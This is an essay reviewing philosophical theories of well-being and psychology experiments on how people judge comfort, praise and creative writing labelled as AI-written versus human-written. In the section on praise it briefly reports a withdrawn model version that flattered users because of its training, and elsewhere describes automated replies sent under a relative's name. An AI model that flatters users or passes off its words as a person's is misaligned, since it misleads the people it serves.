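| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter an experience machine | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take an experience pill | 47% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an unknown life | 54% |
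| De Brigard | Leave the machine for prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, happier in the machine | 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 90% |

The drop from 84% to 54% suggests that some people refuse because they are attached to the life they already have. But status quo bias cannot be the whole explanation, because everyone in De Brigard's survey had the machine as their status quo, and in two of the groups about half still wanted to leave the only life they had known. The prison result reflects how unpleasant the alternative was. The groups were also small, with about 24 people each, and Weijers's students were different people answering different questions.

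In De Brigard's scenario, leaving the machine also means losing everyone the participant has ever known. Weijers notes that experiments by Smith (2011) suggest this loss may considerably inflate the apparent bias. A participant who stays connected out of loyalty to friends hardly shows that only pleasure matters, even if the friends turn out to be simulated.

Weijers tried to isolate the bias, with mixed results. In 2011 he compared recommendations for a stranger who had always lived in reality with those for a stranger who had spent half his life in the machine. The share recommending the machine was 48% in the first case and 60% in the second, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance (one-tailed p = 0.051). In 2012, what appears to be the same comparison found almost no difference (p = 0.457). If it is the same comparison, most of the gap between Weijers's two rows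 in the table comes from other changes, such as deciding for a stranger and making the machine life clearly more enjoyable. Löhr reports in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019) that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it. Philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

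Some people also turn down the machine because they misread the example. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's survey rejected the example's terms, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down.

One objection to Rowland's near-unanimous result is that participants gave up no pleasure by choosing reality, and the form had no option for "it makes no difference". But participants explained their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality indicated that it made no difference. Most wrote that reality mattered in itself. Together with Weijers's 45%, this suggests that many people give reality some weight but would trade it for enough pleasure. That is a problem for strict hedonism if people's considered judgements are evidence about well-being, but it doesn't support the view that contact with reality outweighs everything else.

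De Brigard (2025) still disagrees in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adding risk aversion to the list of explanations and pointing to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But Second Life is an awkward example for the question about sources, because other people control most of the characters users meet there.

None of these experiments concerned comfort, praise or art. An honest chatbot resembles the pill more than the tank, since its user stays in the ordinary world and knows what is making them feel better. People were much more willing to take the pill, but nearly half still refused.

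### Getting what one wants without knowing it

*Desire theories* of well-being support source preferences most directly. On these theories, a person's life goes better when what they want actually happens, whether or not they feel satisfied. If the woman wanted comfort from her sister, the automatic reply left that desire unfulfilled, however comforted she felt.

Parfit uses the desire not to be deceived to illustrate the contrast. Someone with this desire might falsely believe that everyone is honest with them. That belief is good enough on a theory that counts only preferences about one's own state of mind, but if the theory also counts preferences about the rest of one's life, the deception is bad for them even if they never suspect it.

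Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. If every fulfilled desire made its owner's life better, this recovery would be good for Parfit, which he finds implausible. James Griffin made the same complaint in *Well-Being* (1986), writing that people's desires "spread themselves so widely over the world" that many of them cannot plausibly affect their own well-being. Heathwood quotes this passage in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* and adds that the problem still has no generally accepted solution.

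A defender of source preferences should want a restriction that excludes the desire for the stranger's recovery but not "I want this comfort to come from a person". Parfit's *Success Theory* counts only desires about one's own life. The desire for comfort from a person clearly counts, since it concerns what someone else does for the person who has it. A general wish that people should console one another would not count, even if reworded as "I want to live in a world where people console one another", because Parfit rejects the same move when an exile wants to live the life of someone whose children are flourishing.

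This line is harder to draw with art. "I want the picture on my wall to be by a person" seems to be about the owner's life, while "I want there to be human painters" does not. A radio listener's wish for the songs to come from human singers falls somewhere in between.

Heathwood describes a stricter test that Mark Overvold proposed in 1980. Under this test, a desire counts only if the thing desired could not happen at a time when the person doesn't exist. My desire to receive comfort from a person tonight passes, because I must exist tonight to receive it. A wish that a human had composed some eighteenth-century melody fails, because I didn't need to exist for the melody to be composed, though a wish to be *listening to* such a melody could pass. How much of a source preference counts can therefore depend on exactly how one describes it.

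Heathwood thinks both restrictions exclude too much. Many sports fans want their team to win as strongly as they want things for themselves, and a win seems good for them even though the match is not about their lives. This objection doesn't count against the wish for human comfort, which a less restrictive theory would still include.

Griffin did not take "touching" a life to mean affecting how it feels. On that reading, his worry about distance would give a less certain result. He wrote that he would rather have people's real reactions, even bitter ones, than live among perfect actors who simulated love and affection for him. This is close to a preference about where a benefit comes from, and on Griffin's view it bears on a person's good even if they can't spot the acting.

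Heathwood has defended a restriction with the opposite result. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006) develops a version of the desire theory on which a person benefits when they want something and *believe* that they have it. Parfit never learns that the stranger recovered, so the recovery doesn't benefit him. But the woman believes that her sister wrote, so she gets the full benefit. Her wish for human comfort counts only when she knows or suspects that it has not come true. This version solves the problem of remote desires by returning to the experience-based view that desire theorists usually want to avoid. Heathwood argues that the best form of the desire theory is a form of hedonism.

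Parfit also distinguishes desires about a particular moment from desires about a whole life or a large part of it, and this distinction bears on how developers use approval data. He imagines a drug in endless supply that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant but causes an intense desire for another dose every morning. If well-being were the sum of all fulfilled desires, making someone an addict would benefit them enormously, because thousands of strong desires would outweigh one steady wish not to be an addict. Parfit finds this absurd and prefers to count only the wider desires, which already take the daily ones into account.

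A record of thumbs-up clicks adds up daily preferences. A man might want and enjoy a chatbot's reply every evening, while wanting on the whole a life in which friends console him. Hundreds of approving clicks would not show which of these preferences matters more for his good. The comparison with the drug is limited, because the replies do comfort him and the doses give no pleasure. Even so, it is a reason not to treat a long run of satisfied requests as proof that his life is going the way he wants.

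Desire theories have the uncomfortable consequence that a wish for comfort from a friend counts the same as an equally strong wish for comfort from someone born in March. Many philosophers respond by counting only *informed preferences*, those a person would keep if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, but someone could be well informed and still care about March birthdays. Parfit mentions John Rawls's example of a man who, fully aware of the alternatives, prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. If the wish for comfort from a friend seems to have a better claim, the explanation must be something other than the person's wanting it.

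### Friendship and authentic happiness

On *objective-list theories*, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit gives knowledge and being a good parent as examples of goods, and deception and manipulation as examples of harms. Many lists also include friendship. Defenders of these theories think people want friends because friendship is good, whereas on a desire theory friendship is good for people because they want it.

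When Nozick returned to the experience machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), he leaned towards the view that people desire contact with reality because it matters, and that it matters "whether or not we desire it". He also described parents imagining a life in which their child is happy because of praise from critics and friends, who snicker behind the child's back. Few would call it a wonderful life, even if the child never learned the truth.

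If friendship is on the list, the sister's message is good for the woman in a way the automatic reply isn't, because writing to someone in trouble is part of being close to them. But the list counts friendship as good whatever people prefer, so the same would be true for someone who would rather talk to a machine. The list also gives little reason to care about the source of a single message. Two sisters with a long and close relationship lose almost nothing if software handles one reply. Someone without any friends doesn't gain a friendship by turning down a chatbot's comfort.

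Parfit ends with a compromise, in which the best things for people are worthwhile activities that they strongly want to be engaged in. Either the activity or the desire might have little or no value without the other. On this view, a friend's dutiful visit would do little good for someone who wishes the friend would leave. But it is hard to believe that the relief a grieving person wants is worth nothing because a machine provided it, so a sensible version of the view would have to treat relief from suffering as good by itself.

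L. W. Sumner gives the individual more authority in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He holds that well-being is *authentic happiness*, an informed and autonomous satisfaction with one's life. Satisfaction is autonomous when it rests on values that are the person's own and not the result of manipulation. Missing information matters only if having it would change how the person feels about their life. On this view, someone who discovers that a partner was unfaithful can decide for themselves whether the happy years were worthless or still good.

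In the case of the sister's account, the test is how the woman would respond if she learned the truth. If she wouldn't mind, the comfort was as good as it seemed. If she would feel that nobody had consoled her, her happiness was less authentic, and she was worse off than she thought. On this test, the importance of the source varies from person to person but doesn't depend on whether anyone finds out. Sumner also accepts that well-being must involve experience, but Bramble's argument about fame still applies to the theory. The sister could switch on the software without changing the woman's feelings, but the authenticity of the woman's happiness would change at that moment.

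### Value that depends on history

Christine Korsgaard's *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983) helps explain how two identical messages could differ in value. Philosophers had often contrasted things that are good in themselves with things that are good as means, as if this were a single distinction. Korsgaard separated where a thing's value comes from, its own nature or something outside it, from how people value it, for its own sake or as a means. Something can therefore be valuable for its own sake because of its relation to something else.

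Kagan's example in *Rethinking Intrinsic Value* (1998) is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. An identical pen would write equally well, but people value Lincoln's for its own sake because of what he did with it. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss a dress that belonged to Princess Diana in *A Distinction in Value* (2000). They argue that people cherish the dress itself, and that the fact that Diana wore it matters because the dress does.

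A message from a sister can be valuable because she wrote it. People keep old letters, and few would accept a perfect copy in exchange. So when people rate a text lower because of its source, they may be responding to its history rather than its quality.

It doesn't follow that the woman is worse off with the copy. A museum that owns Lincoln's pen has something valuable, but the curator's life may be no better for it. To conclude from the original letter's value that it is better for her, we need a further claim, such as that she wants a letter with that history or that receiving it is part of a relationship that is good for her.

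Philosophers of art have argued for decades about a similar question, whether it matters that a painting is a forgery if nobody can see the difference. In 1937 a leading expert hailed *The Supper at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by Vermeer. After the Second World War, the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed to painting it, and its reputation collapsed even though the canvas had not changed.

Alfred Lessing argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that van Meegeren's fake Vermeer was as beautiful after it was exposed as before, and that anyone who thought otherwise was confusing beauty with something else. He thought it lacked originality, because Vermeer's way of painting was an achievement when it was new in the seventeenth century, and van Meegeren could not make it new again in the twentieth. On this view, a machine-made picture can be as beautiful as a human one, and whether it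 lacks anything depends on whether it does something new.

Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that the difference between an original and a copy can matter to a viewer who cannot yet see it. Knowing that one picture is a Rembrandt and the other a copy gives the viewer a reason to look for differences and may help them learn to find some. This explains why labels are useful to people who care about art, but the argument is weaker if nobody could ever learn to tell the two apart.

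Goodman also pointed out that forgery works differently in literature and music than in painting. Any accurately spelled copy of a poem is genuine, so it can't be a forgery. Someone can still pass off a new piece as a lost work by Haydn. A chat message is like a poem in this respect, so the woman has a genuine text attributed to the wrong author.

Denis Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* (1979) gives the account that best fits comfort. Dutton argued that every work of art is partly a performance, and that appreciating it involves understanding what somebody achieved. He imagined a listener who admires a pianist's speed, then learns that engineers sped up the recording. The sound is unchanged, but the listener was admiring a feat that never happened. A forgery misrepresents an achievement in the same way.

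Dutton's argument gives a reason to judge an honestly labelled machine-made picture as a different achievement, but not to call it a fraud, because the picture misrepresents nothing. An automatic reply sent under a sister's name does misrepresent who wrote it, so the woman who gets it is grateful for something her sister never did. When a sister writes the message herself, she stops what she is doing and thinks about what might help, and the message is partly a record of that.

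## How do people react when comfort or praise is labelled as machine-made?

Most people who get comfort from a machine know that it is a machine, unlike the woman whose sister's account answered her, and psychologists have tested how much that knowledge changes. In an early experiment, reported in *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complicated situation they were facing. Another person or Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat then wrote each of them a reply, which the researchers labelled as human or AI, sometimes falsely.

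On average, the AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI, whoever had actually written it. These effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt about equally heard by either source when replies were correctly labelled, according to Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. Yin and colleagues also had independent raters assess the texts, and found that the AI had kept more closely to emotional support, without the many practical suggestions that can leave someone feeling less heard.

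Researchers have since used three designs. In the first, everybody reads machine-written text and only the label changes, so any difference in the ratings is a *label effect*. The second, used by Yin and colleagues, varies the label and the true author independently, which also shows whether the label matters more than the writing. In the third, people choose between two accurately labelled sources before they read anything. This choice comes closest to revealing a source preference, although people may also choose a human because they expect better words.

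### Changing only the label

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. The language model GPT-4 wrote every reply, but some participants believed that another participant was writing to them, and others believed that an AI was.

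People who thought a person had written to them found the reply more empathic than people who thought an AI had, by about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.34). This difference is modest. A randomly chosen person from the human-label group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the AI-label group about 60% of the time. Across the studies, the human label also made replies seem more supportive and left people with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. These results held when the researchers changed the replies' length, the delay before they arrived and the model that wrote them.

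Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The analysis included 272 people and found a somewhat larger effect (d = 0.47). On average, they rated the replies about 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label, so people who knew a machine was answering still found its replies very empathic.

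Labelling replies as AI-written lowered ratings much more for some kinds of reply than for others. Psychologists distinguish between understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring about what happens to them. Rubin and colleagues prompted the AI to emphasise one of these at a time. Replies that showed understanding received almost the same ratings whether they were labelled as human or AI, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*. Replies that expressed shared feeling or concern seemed more empathic when people thought a person had written them. Zhao found a similar pattern, although the difference for understanding was borderline (p = 0.078) rather than absent.

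One possible explanation is that the label gives readers a reason to doubt some of the claims in such a reply. "You must have felt humiliated" can be accurate whoever writes it, but "My heart aches for you" is true only if the writer has feelings. A reader who dismisses the second sentence after learning that a machine wrote it may not believe it, which is different from wanting the comfort to come from a person.

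The pattern also suggests that much of the label effect comes from the variable part of the source penalty, which comparisons between machine-written replies can capture. The fixed part may still be large, because someone can rate a machine's reply as perfectly understanding and still wish that a human had understood them.

*User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (2026) reports both attitudes among people who tried a chatbot for rethinking stressful situations. One complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", which a plainer style might fix. Another disliked "the fact that it was not a real person", which no rewording would change. Others didn't mind, including one who could tell that it was a bot but felt that it was "trying to be understanding".

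Messages labelled as human can also be received less well when readers suspect that AI helped write them. Rubin and colleagues asked participants in the human condition how much they thought AI had helped the writer. Nobody had suggested to them that it had, but the more help they suspected, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply. It isn't clear which caused which, because a reply that seems cold or formulaic may itself make people suspect AI. Zhao found no significant effect of suspicion, perhaps because the sample was smaller. Zhao also wonders whether people now mind less when others use AI to help them write.

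In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) randomly labelled the same advice as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with AI, so differences in ratings can be attributed to the label. Compared with the human label, the mixed label reduced perceived empathy as much as the AI label did (d = 0.26 and 0.27), and perceived reliability by about as much. Readers may have been worried about medical mistakes, but the result is a reason not to treat unlabelled text as neutral. As AI help becomes common, people may suspect it in any polished message and apply part of the same penalty.

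### Changing the author as well

The label effect can be compared with the difference between AI and human writing, which usually favours AI. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review of studies from 2023 and 2024, found higher empathy ratings for chatbots in 13 of 15 studies. The pooled advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. These studies used only text, and the raters were standing in for patients.

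Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested how labels affect ratings of physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions from a Reddit forum. Each of 1,454 people read one question and one answer, imagining that they were the patient. When correctly labelled, ChatGPT's answers scored 3.30 for empathy on a five-point scale, and the physicians' answers scored 2.58. ChatGPT's answers scored highest, at 3.65, when they were labelled as a physician's.

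So the label mattered, but less than the text. But the physicians were an easy comparison, because they were answering strangers on a public forum, and coders who didn't know who had written each answer judged the physicians' to be far more rushed.

In one experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared AI replies with replies from trained crisis-line volunteers. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one human and one AI reply, and picked the reply they thought addressed the experience better. They picked the AI's reply 74% of the time without labels and 62% of the time with accurate labels. In an earlier one, where the human replies came from ordinary people selected for their compassion, the figures were 68% and 57%.

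Ordinary training data lack labelled comparisons like these. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, both drops correspond to an average penalty of about 0.5. Without labels, the AI led the selected writers by about 0.75 and the crisis volunteers by about 1.05, so the labels removed a little more than half of its lead. Separate ratings of compassion show a similar loss.

A penalty of 0.5 is much smaller than the 3 points assumed for the woman who had lost her job. But an average of 0.5 could come from a minority with large penalties and many people with none. The raters were also judging replies to a stranger's bad news, and may have cared less about who wrote a reply than the person who needed it would.

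AI can lose its lead once its work is labelled. In a study of therapy transcripts described in PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, participants first rated the AI transcripts higher for empathy and professionalism, but rated the human ones higher once the researchers revealed which were which.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found much less sign of a label effect. Participants read advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, readers rated the AI's advice higher for quality, understanding and the wish to help. The label made no significant difference to any rating.

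However, 288 of the 931 participants could not correctly recall what the researchers had told them about the author, and the analysis excluded them. The 641 people analysed could recall it at the end, but they may not have been thinking about the label while they read, given that almost a third of participants missed it.

The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the label and an icon on every page. This time 103 of 616 people failed the check. Among the 500 in the analysis, advice labelled as human scored 3.91 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.60 for advice labelled as AI. The human label also raised ratings of how far the writer seemed to share the friend's feelings, but it did not significantly raise ratings of understanding or of the wish to help.

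Festor and colleagues conclude that people respond mainly to the language and only slightly to the label. Their results also depend on a strict threshold, since they counted an effect only if p was below 0.01. By the usual standard of 0.05, the label affected ratings of quality in the first experiment (p = 0.038) and all four ratings in the second. A small label effect that weakens when people overlook the label would explain both experiments.

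The choice of texts may have weakened it further. The researchers used the texts that earlier readers had found most human, so participants may not have fully believed that an AI wrote them. Participants in Ruben and colleagues' study may have had the same doubt. That study also kept only people who could name the stated author, and about twice as many of them had been given the physician label as the chatbot label.

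A reply can be good without making the reader feel close to anyone. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of closeness in 492 students in Germany. The students took turns with an unseen partner answering increasingly personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory. They believed the exchange was live, but the researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance, from real students and from PaLM 2, an older Google model, playing fictional ones. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt by picking one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles.

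When all participants believed their partner was human, personal conversations with the AI produced more closeness than those with real students (4.48 versus 3.85). The AI's messages contained more self-disclosure, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. In small talk, closeness did not differ significantly between the AI and the students. Labelling the partner as AI lowered average closeness in the personal conversations from 4.17 to 3.72, but people still grew closer to partners they believed to be machines.

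Much of that gap seems to have been there almost from the start. Closeness rose by 1.21 points during the main conversation with the human label and by 1.03 with the AI label. Subtracting these gains from the final averages leaves a gap of about 0.27 after the first few introductory questions, more than half of the final 0.45. People apparently felt less close at first to a partner labelled as AI, then grew closer at nearly the same rate as with one labelled as human.

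People also wrote less to a partner they thought was a machine, about 182 words compared with 198, and those who wrote more felt closer. Kleinert and colleagues take the shorter answers as a sign of lower motivation. If so, the label affects how much effort people put into a conversation as well as how they judge it, and less effort may leave them feeling less close. But the link between writing more and feeling closer is a correlation, and people who already feel close may write more.

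The label effect may also have been larger because the model answered as an invented student. Anyone who believed the AI label was reading about the treasured memory of someone who did not exist, and may have responded coolly partly for that reason. The label might have had less effect if the chatbot hadn't claimed to have had a childhood, though it would also have had less to reveal.

The table shows how the average ratings differed when the author or the label changed.

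| Experiment | Rating | AI-written instead of human-written | Human label instead of AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues | Empathy of a medical answer (five points) | +1.02 | +0.30 |
| Festor and colleagues, first | Quality of relationship advice (five points) | +0.44 | +0.17, not significant |
| Festor and colleagues, second | Quality of relationship advice (five points) | +0.59 | +0.31 |
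| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness after a personal conversation (nine points) | +0.34, not significant | +0.45 |

The writing mattered more than the label for medical answers and relationship advice, but the label mattered more for closeness. This makes sense if closeness is partly an attitude toward a particular person, while advice can be useful whoever gives it. Each result comes from a single study, and the studies used different scales and participants, so the contrast is only suggestive.

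### Letting people choose

In all these experiments, participants could not choose the source of the reply they received. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI", then read a reply that really came from the source they had chosen.

In the first two studies, participants imagined 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Student research assistants and GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. The third study used 16 good and bad events and a stronger set of human replies, some from trained crisis responders. In the fourth, participants described six of their own experiences for which they would appreciate empathy, and chose a human or the AI as the source for each. The researchers then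 had replies written to two of these experiences, one for which the participant had chosen a human and one for which the participant had chosen the AI.

The last column of the table gives the AI's lead, apparently on the same seven-point scale in every study. The lead is in overall quality in the first study and in how much the reply made people feel heard in the others.

| Study | Choices that went to the human | People who mostly chose the human | People who mostly chose the AI | AI's lead in ratings |
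|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 152 adults | 57.1% | 61% | 25% | 0.89 |
| 2: 196 students | 57.8% | 69% | 16% | 0.84 |
| 3: 195 students | 62.1% | 72% | 11% | 0.21 |
| 4: 148 adults, own experiences | 58.4% | 48% | 26% | 0.26 |

In every study, people chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". Koko's ratings and its users' later choices differed in the same way. In all four studies, a developer who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the AI served these people better.

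The preference for the human was consistent but not strong, since a split of 50% would mean no preference. The task may have understated the preference, because people who choose between two decks 20 times, mostly for imaginary troubles, have little to lose and may switch out of curiosity.

Some of the people who mostly chose the AI did so by chance rather than because they like machine comfort. If every student in the second study had the same 57.8% chance of picking the human each time, about 18% would still have picked the AI in most rounds, and 16% did. The same calculation gives about 19% for the first study and 20% for the fourth, where the actual figures were 25% and 26%. Some adults therefore leaned steadily towards the AI, but probably fewer than a quarter.

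The researchers also asked participants how much effort had gone into each reply. A popular explanation of the label effect is that people value human comfort because it takes the comforter's time and attention. Rob Morris gave this explanation for Koko, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* repeats it. Replies that seemed to take more effort did receive higher ratings, and in the second and third studies this link was stronger for human replies. But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans.

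Wenger and colleagues suggest that some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person. Or perhaps they were judging how much work the text would have taken a human. Either way, greater apparent effort does not explain why the average participant chose humans. Participants may have wanted a person to make an effort for them, even though that effort was less visible.

The high ratings for AI are limited evidence because people rated only the sources they had chosen. They may have picked the AI for situations in which a machine seemed suitable, and nobody in these studies wanted a human and got a machine. Shi and colleagues did create that mismatch, and the AI did better only among people who had chosen it. The comparison in Wenger's fourth study also excluded people who always chose the same source, who were those with the firmest preferences.

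The humans in these studies were also strangers to the participants. A research assistant can offer a stranger little besides the words, while a friend knows the person's history and will still be there next week. The studies therefore don't show how many people would choose a chatbot over a friend, or how people react when they have known a particular chatbot for months.

Short experiments may also make the AI look better than it is. Between 83% and 90% of the AI replies examined in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* followed a single template, while human replies varied more. Someone who reads only one or two AI replies is unlikely to notice the template. Studies would need to run for weeks to show whether the replies become less comforting with repetition, or whether they make people less lonely.

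Rubin and colleagues let participants choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a person, and many chose to wait. Some were willing to wait days or weeks, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*. Those who waited expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

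Most of these reasons mix a preference about where comfort or praise comes from with a belief about its quality. The wish for someone to care is different, because good wording can't satisfy it if no one is there to care.

Some participants chose to wait for a human to read what they had written, even if no reply came. This is the clearest sign of a source preference in these experiments, because people who expected no reply can't have been waiting for a better-written one. They wanted a person to know what had happened to them. It is unclear how many people would do this outside a study, or for how long.

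*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reaches similar conclusions. AI writes the more empathic text, but that text is less well received when people know its source, and most people still choose a human. The review's four authors include researchers from both Rubin's and Wenger's teams, so it is not an independent check. The experiments also don't settle whether people who choose the human are making a mistake, since that depends on whether they wanted only to be comforted.

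### Praise and good news

Researchers have studied praise far less than comfort. The most direct evidence comes from shops. *Machine talk* (Chai, Li and Huang, 2026) reports five studies of how customers respond to compliments from service robots and human staff. Customers preferred praise from humans but were more receptive to flattery from robots.

Chai and colleagues support an explanation based on perceived motives. Customers thought that a human who flattered them was acting selfishly and that one who praised them was being generous, but they saw little motive in a robot. Compared with a human, the robot therefore benefited from this when it flattered customers and was at a disadvantage when it praised them. Anne, in Railton's example, similarly cares about her husband's reasons for his devotion.

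Drawing customers' attention to the robot's thought processes led them to see more motive in what it said and strengthened their preference for praise over flattery. Making the robot look more human did not change what they inferred. People's reactions seem to depend less on whether the speaker is a machine than on whether they think it intends anything by what it says.

However, customers who think a machine has no reason to flatter them may be too trusting, because they overlook the people who built or installed it. The shop that installed a robot wants a sale, and a chatbot's developer may want users to come back. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew flattered people because of how the company had trained it.

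Cheng and colleagues' experiment on imagined disputes seems to show the opposite, because a human label raised people's ratings of the reply. The different settings could explain this, since a sales assistant has an obvious reason to flatter a customer, while an anonymous adviser has no such reason to take someone's side in a quarrel. People may also be swayed by a machine's approval even when they rate it lower than a person's, as they were in that experiment.

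Replies to good news offer some indirect evidence. In the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, raters found the AI more compassionate than the human writers for both good and bad experiences, but its lead over the selected writers was smaller for good news (0.24 points on a five-point scale) than for bad (0.67). The researchers suggest that people may especially want someone close to share their good news, which would make it harder for any stranger's words to stand out. They found no sign that the effect of labels differed between good and bad news.

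Congratulating someone on a new job is different from judging their work, though. None of these experiments gave people identical praise for something they had made and varied only its apparent source. They also didn't let people choose between a human's praise and a machine's, as Wenger and colleagues did with comfort. And the people giving praise were sales staff or strangers, while the praise that matters most to a student usually comes from a teacher whose opinion she respects.

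Students may prefer praise labelled as their teacher's simply because they trust the teacher's judgement more. To rule that out, researchers could first convince students that a machine marks essays as reliably as their teacher does, then ask whether the teacher or the machine should read their next essay.

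## How do people react when art and writing are labelled as machine-made?

Readers rate a poem lower when they learn that a machine wrote it, even though they have less reason to feel misled than someone who has just received a machine's sympathy, since a poem doesn't promise to care about its reader. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments on creative writing with 27,491 people, most of which tested whether anything would make this effect disappear.

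In each experiment, participants read a short poem or story. The researchers told some of them that an AI had written it and others that a person had, usually "a participant in a prior study". The text was the same under both labels, and ChatGPT had written it in all but one experiment. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research for publishers, reports that the AI label significantly lowered ratings in 14 of the 16 experiments, and by 6.2% on average. The average label effect (d = 0.24) was slightly smaller than the one Rubin and colleagues measured for comfort.

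### Trying to remove the penalty

The first five experiments varied the text. In one, the penalty for machine writing was smaller for a story about aliens than for one about people, as we would expect if readers mark down machine writing because machines have never lived a human life. That difference did not appear in a follow-up with 3,510 people. Changing the narrator's perspective, the emotional tone or the format also made no consistent difference.

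Raj and colleagues then tried to change how people approached the text by asking some of 3,590 participants to judge its artistry and the others to judge its objective quality and coherence. The penalty was similar in both groups. In another experiment, some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities. The article raised their opinion of those abilities, but they still penalised the AI's writing. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a portrait seemed to increase the penalty at first, but the researchers did not find this increase when they repeated the test.

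If the penalty came only from low expectations of machines, it should shrink when people's opinion of machines rises. The experiment with the article therefore gives some evidence that readers have a source preference, but the evidence is weak because someone can accept that AI recognises emotions well and still expect it to write a dull story.

The last three experiments tested shared authorship. In one, 1,572 people read human-written, prize-winning stories from a *Writer's Digest* competition. Some participants believed that a person had written the story alone, some that an AI had, and some that a person had used an AI. The label for AI alone lowered the story's appeal by 0.393 points and the label for a person using AI by 0.390, so readers gave the story no extra credit for the person's part in it. The penalty applied even to human prose, so it isn't limited to the sort that ChatGPT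 produces.

### An experiment that found no penalty

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) used a similar design and found no statistically significant effect of the author label. Its 254 participants each read one of two cheerful summer stories, about 200 words long, that Anthropic's Claude had written. Some saw the story credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", some saw it credited to Claude, and the rest saw no author. Ratings of creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend the story, each on a seven-point scale, averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label.

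The experiment was too small to contradict Raj and colleagues' result. The gap between the human and AI labels is about d = 0.14. With roughly 80 people per label, the margin of error is about 0.31, so the data are compatible with Raj's 0.24, with no effect, and with a slight advantage for the AI label. If the true effect were 0.24, an experiment of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 270 people per label.

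Some participants may also have missed or forgotten the label. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, 43 of the 300 recruits could not say afterwards who the stated author was, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis.

Reactions also varied with participants' opinion of AI. Those with a low opinion were less willing to recommend a story when they thought Claude had written it, while those with a high opinion showed little or no such reluctance.

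People sometimes rate writing lower when it is labelled as AI-written without acting differently. In an experiment with 654 people, Martin Abel of Bowdoin College labelled a short story as human-written or AI-written and asked how much participants would pay, or how much work they would do, to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their assessments of the story but did not change how long they spent reading or how much they would pay or work to finish, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing over AI writing.

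These people's source preference may have been mostly an aspiration. Or people halfway through a story may want to know what happens, whoever wrote it, and would show the preference more clearly when choosing their next book. Raj and colleagues have a little evidence on that choice. They offered 864 people the chance to give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece, and the AI label made no significant difference. But in that experiment, the plain AI label had no significant effect on the story's appeal either.

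### Effort and authenticity

The *effort heuristic* is people's tendency to think better of something if they believe more work went into it. Todasco and Cesare asked participants how long the author had spent on the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes with the human label, 75 minutes with no label and 6 minutes with the AI label. In all three groups, people who gave longer estimates tended to enjoy the story more.

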